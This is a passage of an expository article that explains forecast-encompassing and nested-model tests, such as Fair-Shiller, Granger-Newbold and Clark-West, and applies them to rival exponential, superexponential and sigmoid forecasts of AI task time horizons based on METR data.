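A forecaster can combine two models before getting a significant result. The estimated weight will be somewhat wrong, which adds to the expected squared error of the combined forecast. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the added error as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example above, that is about 0.87/*n*, or 0.87/(*n* − 2) with normal errors and a small sample. The best weight would reduce the error by 0.13, so using an estimated weight improves the forecast, on average, after about nine outcomes, far fewer than anyone would need to show that it helps.

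Giving two forecasts equal weight is often better than estimating the weights. James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages beat more sophisticated combinations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one explanation, which is that the estimated weight can be further from the best weight than one half is.

Suppose that model 2's typical error is only 10% larger than model 1's, again with a correlation of 0.3. Equal weights then give a mean squared error of 0.718, and the best weights give 0.710. An estimated weight would need about 100 outcomes to beat equal weights on average. With typical errors of 1 and 1.5, however, equal weights give a mean squared error of 1.04, slightly worse than using model 1 alone. So a simple average is a good default for models of similar quality, but not when one is much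 worse. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that averaging also helps more when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated.

### The regression tests

Researchers test for encompassing by running a regression on past forecasts and outcomes. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compares the three usual versions. In these, *y* is the outcome, *f*1 and *f*2 are the forecasts, *e*1 and *e*2 are their errors, and α is a constant that allows for bias. The null hypothesis in each version is that model 1 encompasses model 2.

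| Version | Regression | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-Shiller | *y* = α + β1*f*1 + β2*f*2 | β2 = 0 |
| Granger-Newbold | *e*1 = α + λ(*e*1 − *e*2) | λ = 0 |
| Chong-Hendry | *e*1 = α + δ*f*2 | δ = 0 |

The Granger-Newbold version assumes the two weights sum to one, so λ is the best weight from the formula above. The Chong-Hendry version checks whether model 2's forecasts predict model 1's errors. The Fair-Shiller version leaves both weights free.

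Clements and Harvey showed that the three versions can disagree. Suppose that model 1 forecasts the direction of every movement correctly but doubles its size, while model 2's forecast is the correct movement plus an equal amount of noise. Model 2 contains no information that model 1 lacks, and the Fair-Shiller regression correctly halves model 1's forecast and ignores model 2. The Granger-Newbold regression puts a weight of 0.5 on model 2, because its weights must sum to one and it can shrink model 1's exaggerated forecasts only by giving some weight to model 2. The Chong-Hendry coefficient is −0.5. In the cases that Clements and Harvey examined, the three versions always agreed when the forecasts came from models with properly fitted parameters, but not always when the forecasts used information inefficiently, as a person's judgement might.

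The Fair-Shiller version is the safest if there is enough data to estimate its extra coefficient. With only a few outcomes, the Granger-Newbold version is more practical, as long as someone first checks that neither model's forecasts are systematically exaggerated.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the ordinary significance test for the Granger-Newbold regression is unreliable when the forecast errors are not normally distributed. Their alternative divides the average of *e*1(*e*1 − *e*2) by its standard error, just as the Diebold-Mariano test does with the loss differential. A large positive value indicates that model 2 has information that model 1 lacks.

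For the eight invented quarters, the test of whether B encompasses A gives a statistic of 7.6 if the models always missed in opposite directions, and −1.4 if they always missed in the same direction. So even eight outcomes can reveal a very large benefit from combining. But they are too few to establish a benefit of 13%, because the 95% interval around a weight of 0.23 would run from about −0.28 to 0.74. A forecaster who saw that interval would not know whether to give model 2 a negative weight or rely mostly on it.

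### Four possible results from one model

Testing in both directions can have four outcomes: A encompasses B, B encompasses A, each contains information the other lacks, or the test is inconclusive. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (Fair, 2018) provides examples of all four. It compares forecasts from DSGE models with forecasts from simple equations based only on past values. DSGE models are structural, meaning that they derive the economy's path from assumptions about how households, firms and central banks behave. The study is therefore the closest parallel in economics to comparing a structural model of AI with a trend model.

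The table shows his results for one structural model, with forecasts made from 1992 to 2016. It gives each regression coefficient followed by its t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error). A t-statistic above about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

| What the models forecast | Structural model | Past values | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 4 quarters ahead | 1.08, t = 4.5 | −0.04, t = 0.1 in size | Structural model encompasses past values |
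| Price level, 4 quarters ahead | 0.01, t = 0.1 | 0.55, t = 4.0 | Past values encompass structural model |
| Consumption, 4 quarters ahead | 0.68, t = 2.1 | 1.07, t = 2.3 | Each adds something |
| Investment, 8 quarters ahead | 0.07, t = 0.2 | 0.24, t = 0.4 | The data cannot say |

The same model was informative about GDP but useless for forecasting prices, so it makes little sense to ask whether a structural model contains information without naming the quantity and the forecast horizon. A model of AI progress might likewise help forecast computing power but not task time horizons.

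The verdicts in the first two rows also rest on evidence of different strength. The coefficient on the structural model's price forecasts has a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.17, which is good evidence that those forecasts add little. For GDP, the interval for the coefficient on the forecasts from past values runs from about −1 to 0.9, so even Fair's 97 forecasts don't show that these simple equations were uninformative.

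Both models' coefficients can also be non-significant because the models are too similar. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, compared two commercial forecasting firms, Data Resources and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates. Neither firm's forecasts were significant when the other's were in the regression, although both did well against several simpler models. The firms seemed to be using much the same information, so the regression could not separate their contributions.

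The timing of forecasts also affects the comparison. In Fair and Shiller's study, a survey of economists dominated the other one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but the economists had answered later in the quarter, when they knew more. The commercial firms' forecasts had significant negative coefficients in regressions that included the survey. Fair and Shiller explained how this could happen even if the firms had used their information perfectly. If only a third of the economists had taken the latest news into account, the survey average would contain only a third of the proper reaction. Multiplying the average by three and subtracting twice the older forecast would recover the full reaction, so the older forecast would get a negative coefficient. A survey of AI forecasters taken just after a major release could produce the same pattern.

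### Forecasts that share an upward trend

Nearly every model of AI progress predicts that capabilities will rise, and they have risen. A regression on the raw levels is therefore almost meaningless, because any rising forecast will seem to explain AI progress very well. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the logarithm of the task time horizon rises by about 0.7 doublings a quarter. If actual results scatter around that line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the calendar date alone accounts for about 91% of the variation in the logarithm over eight quarters.

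Fair and Shiller avoided this by subtracting the last value known when the forecast was made:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *s*) = α + β[*f*A(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *s*)] + γ[*f*B(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *s*)]

Here *s* is the forecast horizon, and all values are in logarithms for a quantity that grows exponentially. The regression relates the actual change to the changes that A and B predicted. The Granger-Newbold version removes the trend by using errors instead of changes. The Chong-Hendry version removes the trend only from its left side, which is an error, while its right side is a forecast that keeps rising. If model 1's errors drift upward, any rising forecast will seem to predict them.

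When the regression uses changes, it cannot distinguish the simplest trend models from the constant α. For example, a model that always adds 0.7 doublings to the latest measurement predicts the same change every quarter. The constant is already, in effect, an exponential trend with a growth rate fitted to the outcomes. A rival model gets a significant coefficient only if it predicts when growth will be faster or slower than average. This test is demanding, but it is fair for a structural model meant to explain changes in the growth rate.

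*Statistical tests of the predictive content* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses a similar comparison to find the horizon beyond which forecasts become uninformative. It counts a forecast as uninformative once its error variance is at least as large as the variance of the outcome. For AI progress, the natural outcome to use is the growth rate, because the level has no stable variance.

### Events and whole distributions

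The same regressions work for events that either happen or don't, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, because the Brier score is a squared loss. Clements and Harvey found that the condition for encompassing is the same under the log score.

A weighted average of probabilities cannot exceed the highest of them, even when the combined evidence justifies a higher probability. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 70% through independent evidence. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, but their combined evidence justifies 84%. Adding their log-odds gives 84%, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are L(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

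Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, used log-odds in a probit regression:

P(recession) = Φ(β0 + βA·L(*p*A) + βB·L(*p*B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Model A used warning signals that switch on when an economic indicator is unusually weak, and model B used the indicators themselves. If βB is zero, B's probabilities add no information to A's. For forecasts made three months ahead, with a machine-learning version of B, βA was 0.59 with a p-value below 0.001 and βB was 0.03 with a p-value of 0.69. In a probit regression, a coefficient of about 0.6 on the log-odds and a constant near zero leave a probability almost unchanged, so a βA of 0.59 gives A's forecasts close to full weight.

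The sample covered 420 months, including 36 from just four recessions. A model that identifies the start of a recession will usually get its other months right too. Billakanti and Shin don't mention correcting for serial correlation in their description of the test, so the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

When models forecast whole distributions, researchers can mix the distributions. If *p*A(*y*) and *p*B(*y*) are the densities that the two models gave to the outcome, the pooled density is (1 − *w*)*p*A(*y*) + *w*·*p*B(*y*). The best weight *w* gives the lowest average log score, and A encompasses B if that weight is zero. The best weight is positive whenever the average of *p*B(*y*)/*p*A(*y*) over the outcomes exceeds 1.

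Here is an invented example with four outcomes. A is a confident trend model, and B is a structural model with a wide range:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Density from B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.51 |
| Pool with 27% on B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.19 |

B did worse than A on three of the four outcomes and on average. It still gets 27% of the weight because A gave the fourth outcome, a surprise, a probability near zero and B did not. Geweke and Amisano (2011), in *Optimal prediction pools*, found the same pattern in real data. When they pooled six models of US stock returns, the best pool gave positive weights to some models that were clearly inferior by the usual scores. They also showed that removing one model can reduce another's weight to zero, so the weight is not a fixed measure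 of a model's worth.

In the invented example, the evidence for B comes entirely from the fourth outcome. If that quarter had been ordinary, B's best weight would have been zero. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) develops encompassing tests for forecasts of the average loss in the worst cases.

### When one curve contains the other

Rival growth curves for AI are often nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. An exponential trend in the task time horizon *h* is a straight line in logarithms, log *h* = *a* + *bt*. Adding a term *ct*² gives a simple superexponential model, in which the growth rate rises over time if *c* is positive. If *c* is zero, the model reduces to the exponential.

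The larger model can forecast worse than the smaller one, even though it can set *c* to zero, because the forecaster has to estimate *c* from noisy data and the estimate will never be exactly zero. Suppose growth is exponential and the modellers have 17 quarterly measurements. The superexponential curve's expected squared error is then 33% higher than the exponential's for forecasts one quarter ahead and 132% higher for forecasts four quarters ahead. The gap widens because the effect of a small error in *c* grows with the square of time.

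Equal accuracy between the two curves is therefore evidence that growth is accelerating. The Diebold-Mariano test does not correct for this handicap. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2005) reports 48 sets of simulations in which the extra terms had no real effect. In the median set, the unadjusted test at the 10% level favoured the larger model in fewer than 1% of samples. A test that favours the larger model so rarely when the extra terms have no effect will also miss many real effects.

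Clark and West's remedy is to give the larger model credit for its estimation noise. For each outcome they calculate

*e*1² − [*e*2² − (*f*1 − *f*2)²]

where model 1 is the smaller model. They then check whether the average is significantly above zero, using a one-sided test with a critical value of 1.645 for the 5% level. In their simulations, the adjusted test had a median false positive rate of about 8% at the 10% level. A little algebra turns the expression into 2*e*1(*e*1 − *e*2), which is twice the quantity that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold average. The adjusted accuracy test is thus an encompassing test.

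The usual critical values are only approximate here. If the smaller model is correct, the two models' forecasts become identical as the data accumulate, so both the average difference and its variance shrink towards zero. *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 1999) derives the correct distribution for forecasts one period ahead. With one extra parameter, and as many forecasts as there were observations in the first fit, the 10% critical value is 0.955, compared with 1.282 under the normal distribution. The paper also proposes a new statistic that divides by the larger model's mean squared error instead of the shrinking variance. This statistic had the most power in small samples.

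Clark and McCracken tested whether unemployment helps to predict US inflation. All the encompassing tests indicated that it does, but none of the tests of equal accuracy did.

Curves in time create a further problem because *t* and *t*² grow without limit, while the standard theory assumes predictors with stable averages. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) offers a test that allows for such trends and for forecasts several periods ahead, and still uses normal critical values. The test compares the average of *e*1² with a weighted average of *e*1*e*2. With 20 outcomes, a researcher might calculate the weighted average by averaging the first eight and the last twelve separately, then taking the mean of the two results. Each early outcome then counts more than each late one. This unequal weighting keeps the variance of the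 difference between the two averages from vanishing when the models are the same.

Margaritella and Stauskas (2024) think the tests in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* should become the new standard. The tests have two drawbacks for AI. The researcher has to choose where to split the data, which affects the answer, and the theory assumes many more outcomes than two years of quarterly results provide.

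A significant result from any of these nested tests means that the extra term is probably real. The larger model may still not forecast better at present, because the estimate of *c* may be too noisy. Giacomini and White's comparison of forecasting methods is the right test for choosing which forecast to use.

### A trend model against a structural model of AI

There appears to be no published encompassing test between two models of AI progress. The AI Futures Model, which starts from METR's trend and adjusts it, shows how one could work. Write the structural forecast as the trend forecast plus an adjustment *a*, in doublings. The difference *e*1 − *e*2 is then exactly *a*, and the Granger-Newbold regression becomes

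trend model's error = α + λ*a*

So the test is whether the structural model's adjustments predict the trend model's errors. If λ is 1, the adjustments are the right size. If it is 0.5, they go in the right direction but are twice as large as they should be. If it is 0, the trend model encompasses the structural model. If it is negative, the adjustments make the forecast worse.

The number of outcomes needed depends on how much the adjustments vary. Suppose they are exactly right on average, and other surprises and measurement error together have a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. If the adjustments have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, about 56 independent outcomes give an 80% chance of detecting them. If their standard deviation is only 0.1 doublings, the same chance requires about 500. Two models fitted to the same data tend to agree closely over the next few quarters and differ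 mainly in later years, so the outcomes that arrive soonest are the least useful for this test.

If the adjustment is the same every time, say +0.3 doublings, the regression can't separate it from the constant. Dropping the constant would let the test count faster predicted growth in the structural model's favor, but it would count equally for any other model with the same adjustment, whatever the reasoning behind it. Even if a varying adjustment passes the test, that doesn't confirm the causes behind it. Clements and Harvey showed that a forecast can add information only because its inputs are correlated with something the other model leaves out. For instance, an adjustment based on the number of AI researchers might pass because hiring rises along with spending on chips.

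The nested-model correction compensates for noise in parameters estimated from data, so it applies only to adjustments that were estimated that way. The AI Futures Model has some parameters that were set by judgement, which have no estimation noise. For those parts, the test by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold applies with its ordinary critical values.

Fair's rules for such comparisons would work well for AI. He recommends that both models cover the same period, because some periods are harder to predict than others. He also recommends that the people who built each model produce its forecasts, because outsiders are more likely to make mistakes with a complicated model. With AI, both groups would also need to record their forecasts on the same dates. Otherwise, a group that published a week after a major release would seem to have the more informative model.

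## Can the data already in hand tell rival growth curves apart?

Every test described so far needs outcomes that arrive after the forecasts. It is quicker to fit rival curves to existing measurements and see which fits best. For AI progress, people mostly dispute whether growth is exponential, superexponential (each doubling quicker than the last) or sigmoid. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

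A curve with more parameters can bend to follow the noise, so it usually fits past data better even if it forecasts worse. Statisticians have several scores meant to correct for this.

### Four ways to score a fit

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a penalty for every parameter:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability (or density) of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower AIC or BIC is better. With 14 data points, an extra parameter raises the penalty by 2 under AIC and by ln 14, or about 2.64, under BIC.

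The expected log predictive density (ELPD) measures how well a curve predicts data it was not fitted to. In its leave-one-out form, the researcher removes one data point, fits the curve to the rest, and records the log of the probability density that the fitted curve gives to the missing point. The researcher repeats this for every point and adds up the results, and a higher total is better. A curve that has fitted the noise predicts the missing points badly, so it tends to score lower even though ELPD has no explicit penalty for complexity.

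A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two curves give to the data, each averaged over the curve's prior. The prior is the distribution of parameter values that the modeller thought plausible before seeing the data. A flexible curve's prior covers many values that fit badly, which lowers its average probability. BIC roughly approximates this calculation without requiring the modeller to choose a prior.

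### Equal fits can have very different futures

Suppose 14 record-setting systems arrive at even intervals over three years. A modeller fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of their task time horizons, and then a quadratic, whose squared term is 0.3*t*², with *t* in years. The mean squared residual is 0.303 for the line and 0.25 for the quadratic. If the errors are normally distributed, the quadratic lowers −2 ln *L*, where *L* is the likelihood, by 14 × ln(0.303/0.25), or 2.7. After the penalties for its extra parameter, the quadratic is ahead by 0.7 points on AIC and by less than 0.1 on BIC, so the two curves are practically tied.

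Over the three years of data, the two curves typically differ by 0.23 doublings, or about 17%. The gap grows to 1.6 doublings (a factor of 3) one year after the last data point and 5.8 doublings (a factor of 56) after three years.

Leave-one-out scores have the same limitation. For 12 of the 14 systems, the data still include neighbours on both sides of the omitted system, so predicting it is interpolation, which both curves do well.

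Bayes factors also depend on the prior. In this example, the extra term is about 1.5 standard errors above zero. If its prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the Bayes factor favours the quadratic by about 1.3 to 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the same data favour the straight line by about 3 to 1.

### Four curves through METR's data

METR's measurements, much like the invented ones, don't clearly separate the rival curves. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed them with a Bayesian model from educational testing, which treats METR's tasks as exam questions of varying difficulty and the AI systems as students. The model makes ability a function of release date, and the analysis tried four shapes for that function. Their ELPD scores differed by at most about 6 points. An ELPD difference is a sum of many noisy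 terms and has its own standard error, and the analysis counted this gap as a tie.

The table shows when each curve reaches a task time horizon of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

| Curve | Parameters | Mean date for 125 years | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
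| Quadratic (superexponential) | 3 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | None |

The exponential's interval is only 28 months wide. It excludes the mean dates of both faster curves and doesn't allow for a ceiling. An interval calculated from a single curve covers only uncertainty about that curve's parameters, which here is smaller than the uncertainty about which curve is right.

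For a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, the estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about that date. The power law allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data pointed to faster growth.

METR staff replied that measurements going back to 2019 might separate the curves better. Adding those older systems brought the ELPD scores even closer together, to within about 3 points. The longer data series also had a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which none of the smooth curves fit well.

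The forecast also depends more on the shape of the curve than on the definition of success. An 80% time horizon can mean the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or on a randomly chosen task. The second definition is much stricter, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In the analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, although a statistician who works with METR got much longer 80% horizons from a similar statistical model. Changing the definition moved the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, while switching from the exponential to the quadratic moved it by about three years.

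### A ceiling of about three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau and continued exponential growth equally well. They fitted a sigmoid to the task time horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

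That comparison strongly favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR's line minimises squared error in logarithms. In minutes, only errors on the newest systems matter much. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 systems totals 5,100, and a single miss of 71 minutes would account for nearly all of that. Predicting 10 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 5 would add only 25.

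A penalty for extra parameters would not have fixed this. BIC calculated from the same errors favours the sigmoid by 35 points, or odds of about 40 million to one. The odds are this extreme because the calculation assumes that errors in minutes are as large for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, which could do tasks of a few seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the different loss functions made the comparison unfair, and that they had scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

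The sigmoid did make a testable prediction, that task time horizons would level off at roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was around June 2025 in this case. The best systems released around then had time horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4) on the task suite that METR used at the time.

AI systems had already passed that level. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page in December 2025, with an estimate of 289 minutes. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February 2026, but their data stopped at a system released in November. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, with an estimate of 12 hours after a correction in March. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they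 trust it*. A 40-hour working week is 12 times the ceiling, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information.

METR changed its tasks during this period, but the sigmoid's ceiling is still too low after adjusting for the change. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours. That is close to the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and far below a working week.

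Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model that multiplies a system's base ability by its reasoning ability, each of which follows a sigmoid. Reasoning here means working through a problem step by step, which companies began training systems to do in 2024. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of sigmoids that take off one after another looks exponential until the last one levels off. Their model put the inflection point for reasoning at June 2026, after which reasoning's contribution could at most double. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that doubling would be complete by late September.

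These failures do not rule out a higher ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling ten times the current record is only 10% below the matching exponential today, which would be too small a gap to detect in METR's data. A related reason METR gives for not fitting sigmoids is that small changes in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The paper's more cautious claim, that past data cannot exclude a plateau, is still correct. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has a much bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which later measurements do not support.

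### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Progress may also change pace suddenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The analysts fitted each curve to data up to a cutoff date, scored it on later data, then added one observation and repeated this. Their main score was the typical error over the six months after the cutoff. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because every prediction is an extrapolation.

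Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. For those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. For the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, although that benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared.

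For METR's measure, the best-performing curve is in effect one exponential followed by a faster one, so its doubling time is constant when extended forward. But several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. One of the eight candidates was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Six months of further data is too little to distinguish such curves reliably.

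The agreement of three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ECI and the task time horizon are so closely correlated that a speed-up in one would probably have appeared in the other. All three consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

METR's own figures show how much the answer depends on where the data begin. For its January 2026 task suite, METR estimated these doubling times:

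| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards (older estimates before 2023) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

A steadily accelerating curve would produce this pattern, and so would a single break in 2024.

### How long two curves take to separate

The next table shows how much the task time horizon would grow under three assumptions: a doubling time of seven months, one of four months, and one that starts at four months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

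| Time from now | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 4 months, shrinking by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 415 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | 3.8 million times |

After a year, growth curves with doubling times of seven and four months differ by a factor of 2.4, or 1.3 doublings. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, with a standard error of nearly one doubling. So even if the starting point were known exactly, one measurement of that quality would not separate the two growth rates at the 5% level. Combining measurements from many systems can separate them. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes seven months.

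Separating the 4-month exponential from the accelerating curve is much harder, because after a year they differ by only 0.39 doublings. GPT-5's task time horizon had a standard error of about 0.5 doublings on the January suite. At that precision, a modeller would need about 14 independent measurements, all a year out, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the precision of the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate, the modeller would need nearly 50. Real measurements are not independent, because METR tests every system on the same tasks. Some of the shared error cancels when researchers compare two systems, but less cancels once the tasks are too easy for the stronger system.

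That had begun to happen with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve gave 50% task time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR also found that counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's results. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct it.

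The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and on those alone the estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the gap arose because a handful of tasks can shift the estimate a lot. The human completion times are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January suite. Using only the private tasks and approximately correcting for errors in those times lowered the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes.

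That is a drop of 1.2 doublings for the newest system, while most of these changes affected older systems much less. In the example with 14 systems, the curvature put the last point only 0.4 doublings above the straight line, so the choice of analysis can create or remove an apparent acceleration. Other corrections raise the estimates. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, made task time horizons 28% to 47% longer.

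METR's November 2026 update addressed the shortage of long tasks. Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the January estimate for systems since 2023 but longer than the January estimate for systems since 2024. It nearly matches the 109-day doubling time since 2024 on METR's original suite. Growth was still rapid in late 2026, but these comparisons can't show whether it was accelerating, especially because the tasks had changed again.

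The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and AI systems did worse on these. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time-horizon curve describes work with checkable answers, and progress on other work may follow a different curve.

### Should theory set the weight?

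If the data favour neither curve, a forecaster's final weights on them will be close to the initial ones, which some forecasters choose on theoretical grounds. *AI 2027* originally gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth. One of its forecasters has explained that this was mainly for conceptual reasons, because the existing measurements hardly distinguish the two.

There are two main arguments that AI's task time horizon will grow superexponentially. The first is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. Going from one-hour projects to ten-hour ones requires many new skills, but a system that can do million-year projects should need few new skills for ten-million-year ones. The second is that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the time horizon has to reach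 infinity by then, whereas exponential growth would keep it finite.

Jacob Hilton of the AI safety research group ARC argued after the release of GPT-5 that it was unreasonable to give a superexponential fit more than about 5% weight. He thought the recent speed-up had a temporary cause. Companies had begun to train systems heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and were increasing the computing power for it from a low base. Once this training used as much computing power as the older methods, that increase would have to slow. He also expected that doubling the length of a task would take about twice as much training computation, because feedback arrives half as often. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce exponential growth in task time horizons.

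Hilton accepted that AI's contribution to AI research would probably make growth superexponential eventually, but he objected to inferring this from the curvature of existing data. He proposed instead fitting an exponential to a period as long as the forecast horizon, so that a one-year forecast would use the last year of data and a five-year forecast would use the last five.

He also rejected the argument from infinite task time horizons because it assumes perfect reliability. A system that succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a single ten-million-year task should be harder than that. The *AI 2027* forecaster considered this objection the main reason to doubt that the time horizon would ever become infinite. But he found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at long enough tasks.

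Even if the theory is right, it does not determine the most important number, which is how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one is shorter by a fixed percentage. The task time horizon becomes infinite in just over three years if that percentage is 10%, in nearly seven years if it is 5%, and in nearly 17 years if it is 2%. After the first year, these curves are only 31%, 12% and 4% above the plain exponential. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) accepted that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth. It added that the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth will be, and that there is little data on this.

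The forecast date also depends on the weight given to each curve. Using the mean dates from the reanalysis of METR's data, a forecaster who gives the quadratic 5% weight and the exponential the rest would put the 125-year crossing in May 2032. A second forecaster who gives the quadratic 50% would put it in March 2031. If new data favoured the quadratic by a Bayes factor of 3, those weights would rise to 14% and 75%, so the two forecasters would still disagree.

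Like Hilton, *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, predicted that reinforcement learning would lose momentum, with growth falling below its rate of ten times a year in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, still amounts to growth of ten times a year, so it shows no sign of that slowdown. It does match what an exponential fitted to recent data would have predicted, and Hilton recommended that method for short forecasts.

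His premise that AI was contributing little to AI research now looks out of date, at least for Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent speed-up to AI use, though METR considered that share very uncertain. METR put the overall speed-up at about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure. The finding makes superexponential growth more plausible than it was in 2025. But if the pace doubles once and then holds steady, growth is still exponential, at a higher rate, and we can't tell from one year of faster growth whether the pace will keep rising.

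AI's progress in mathematics has made Hilton himself less sure. He cites Noam Brown of OpenAI, who noticed that the time people need for the problems AI could solve had grown about tenfold each year, from five seconds to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. At that rate, AI would have reached 15-hour problems in 2026. Instead, it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians can spend thousands of hours on a single problem, and even 1,000 hours would be a 600-fold increase in one year.

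However, solving one problem doesn't show that AI would succeed on 50% of similar problems. People hear about the problems that AI solves and rarely about the failed attempts, and the solved ones may happen to suit AI. Hilton has called for a study that counts attempts on problems of similar difficulty and accounts for the computing power used. He said that if such a study strongly supported a superexponential trend, it would be substantial evidence against his argument and would change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields.

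## What does testing a model on past data show?

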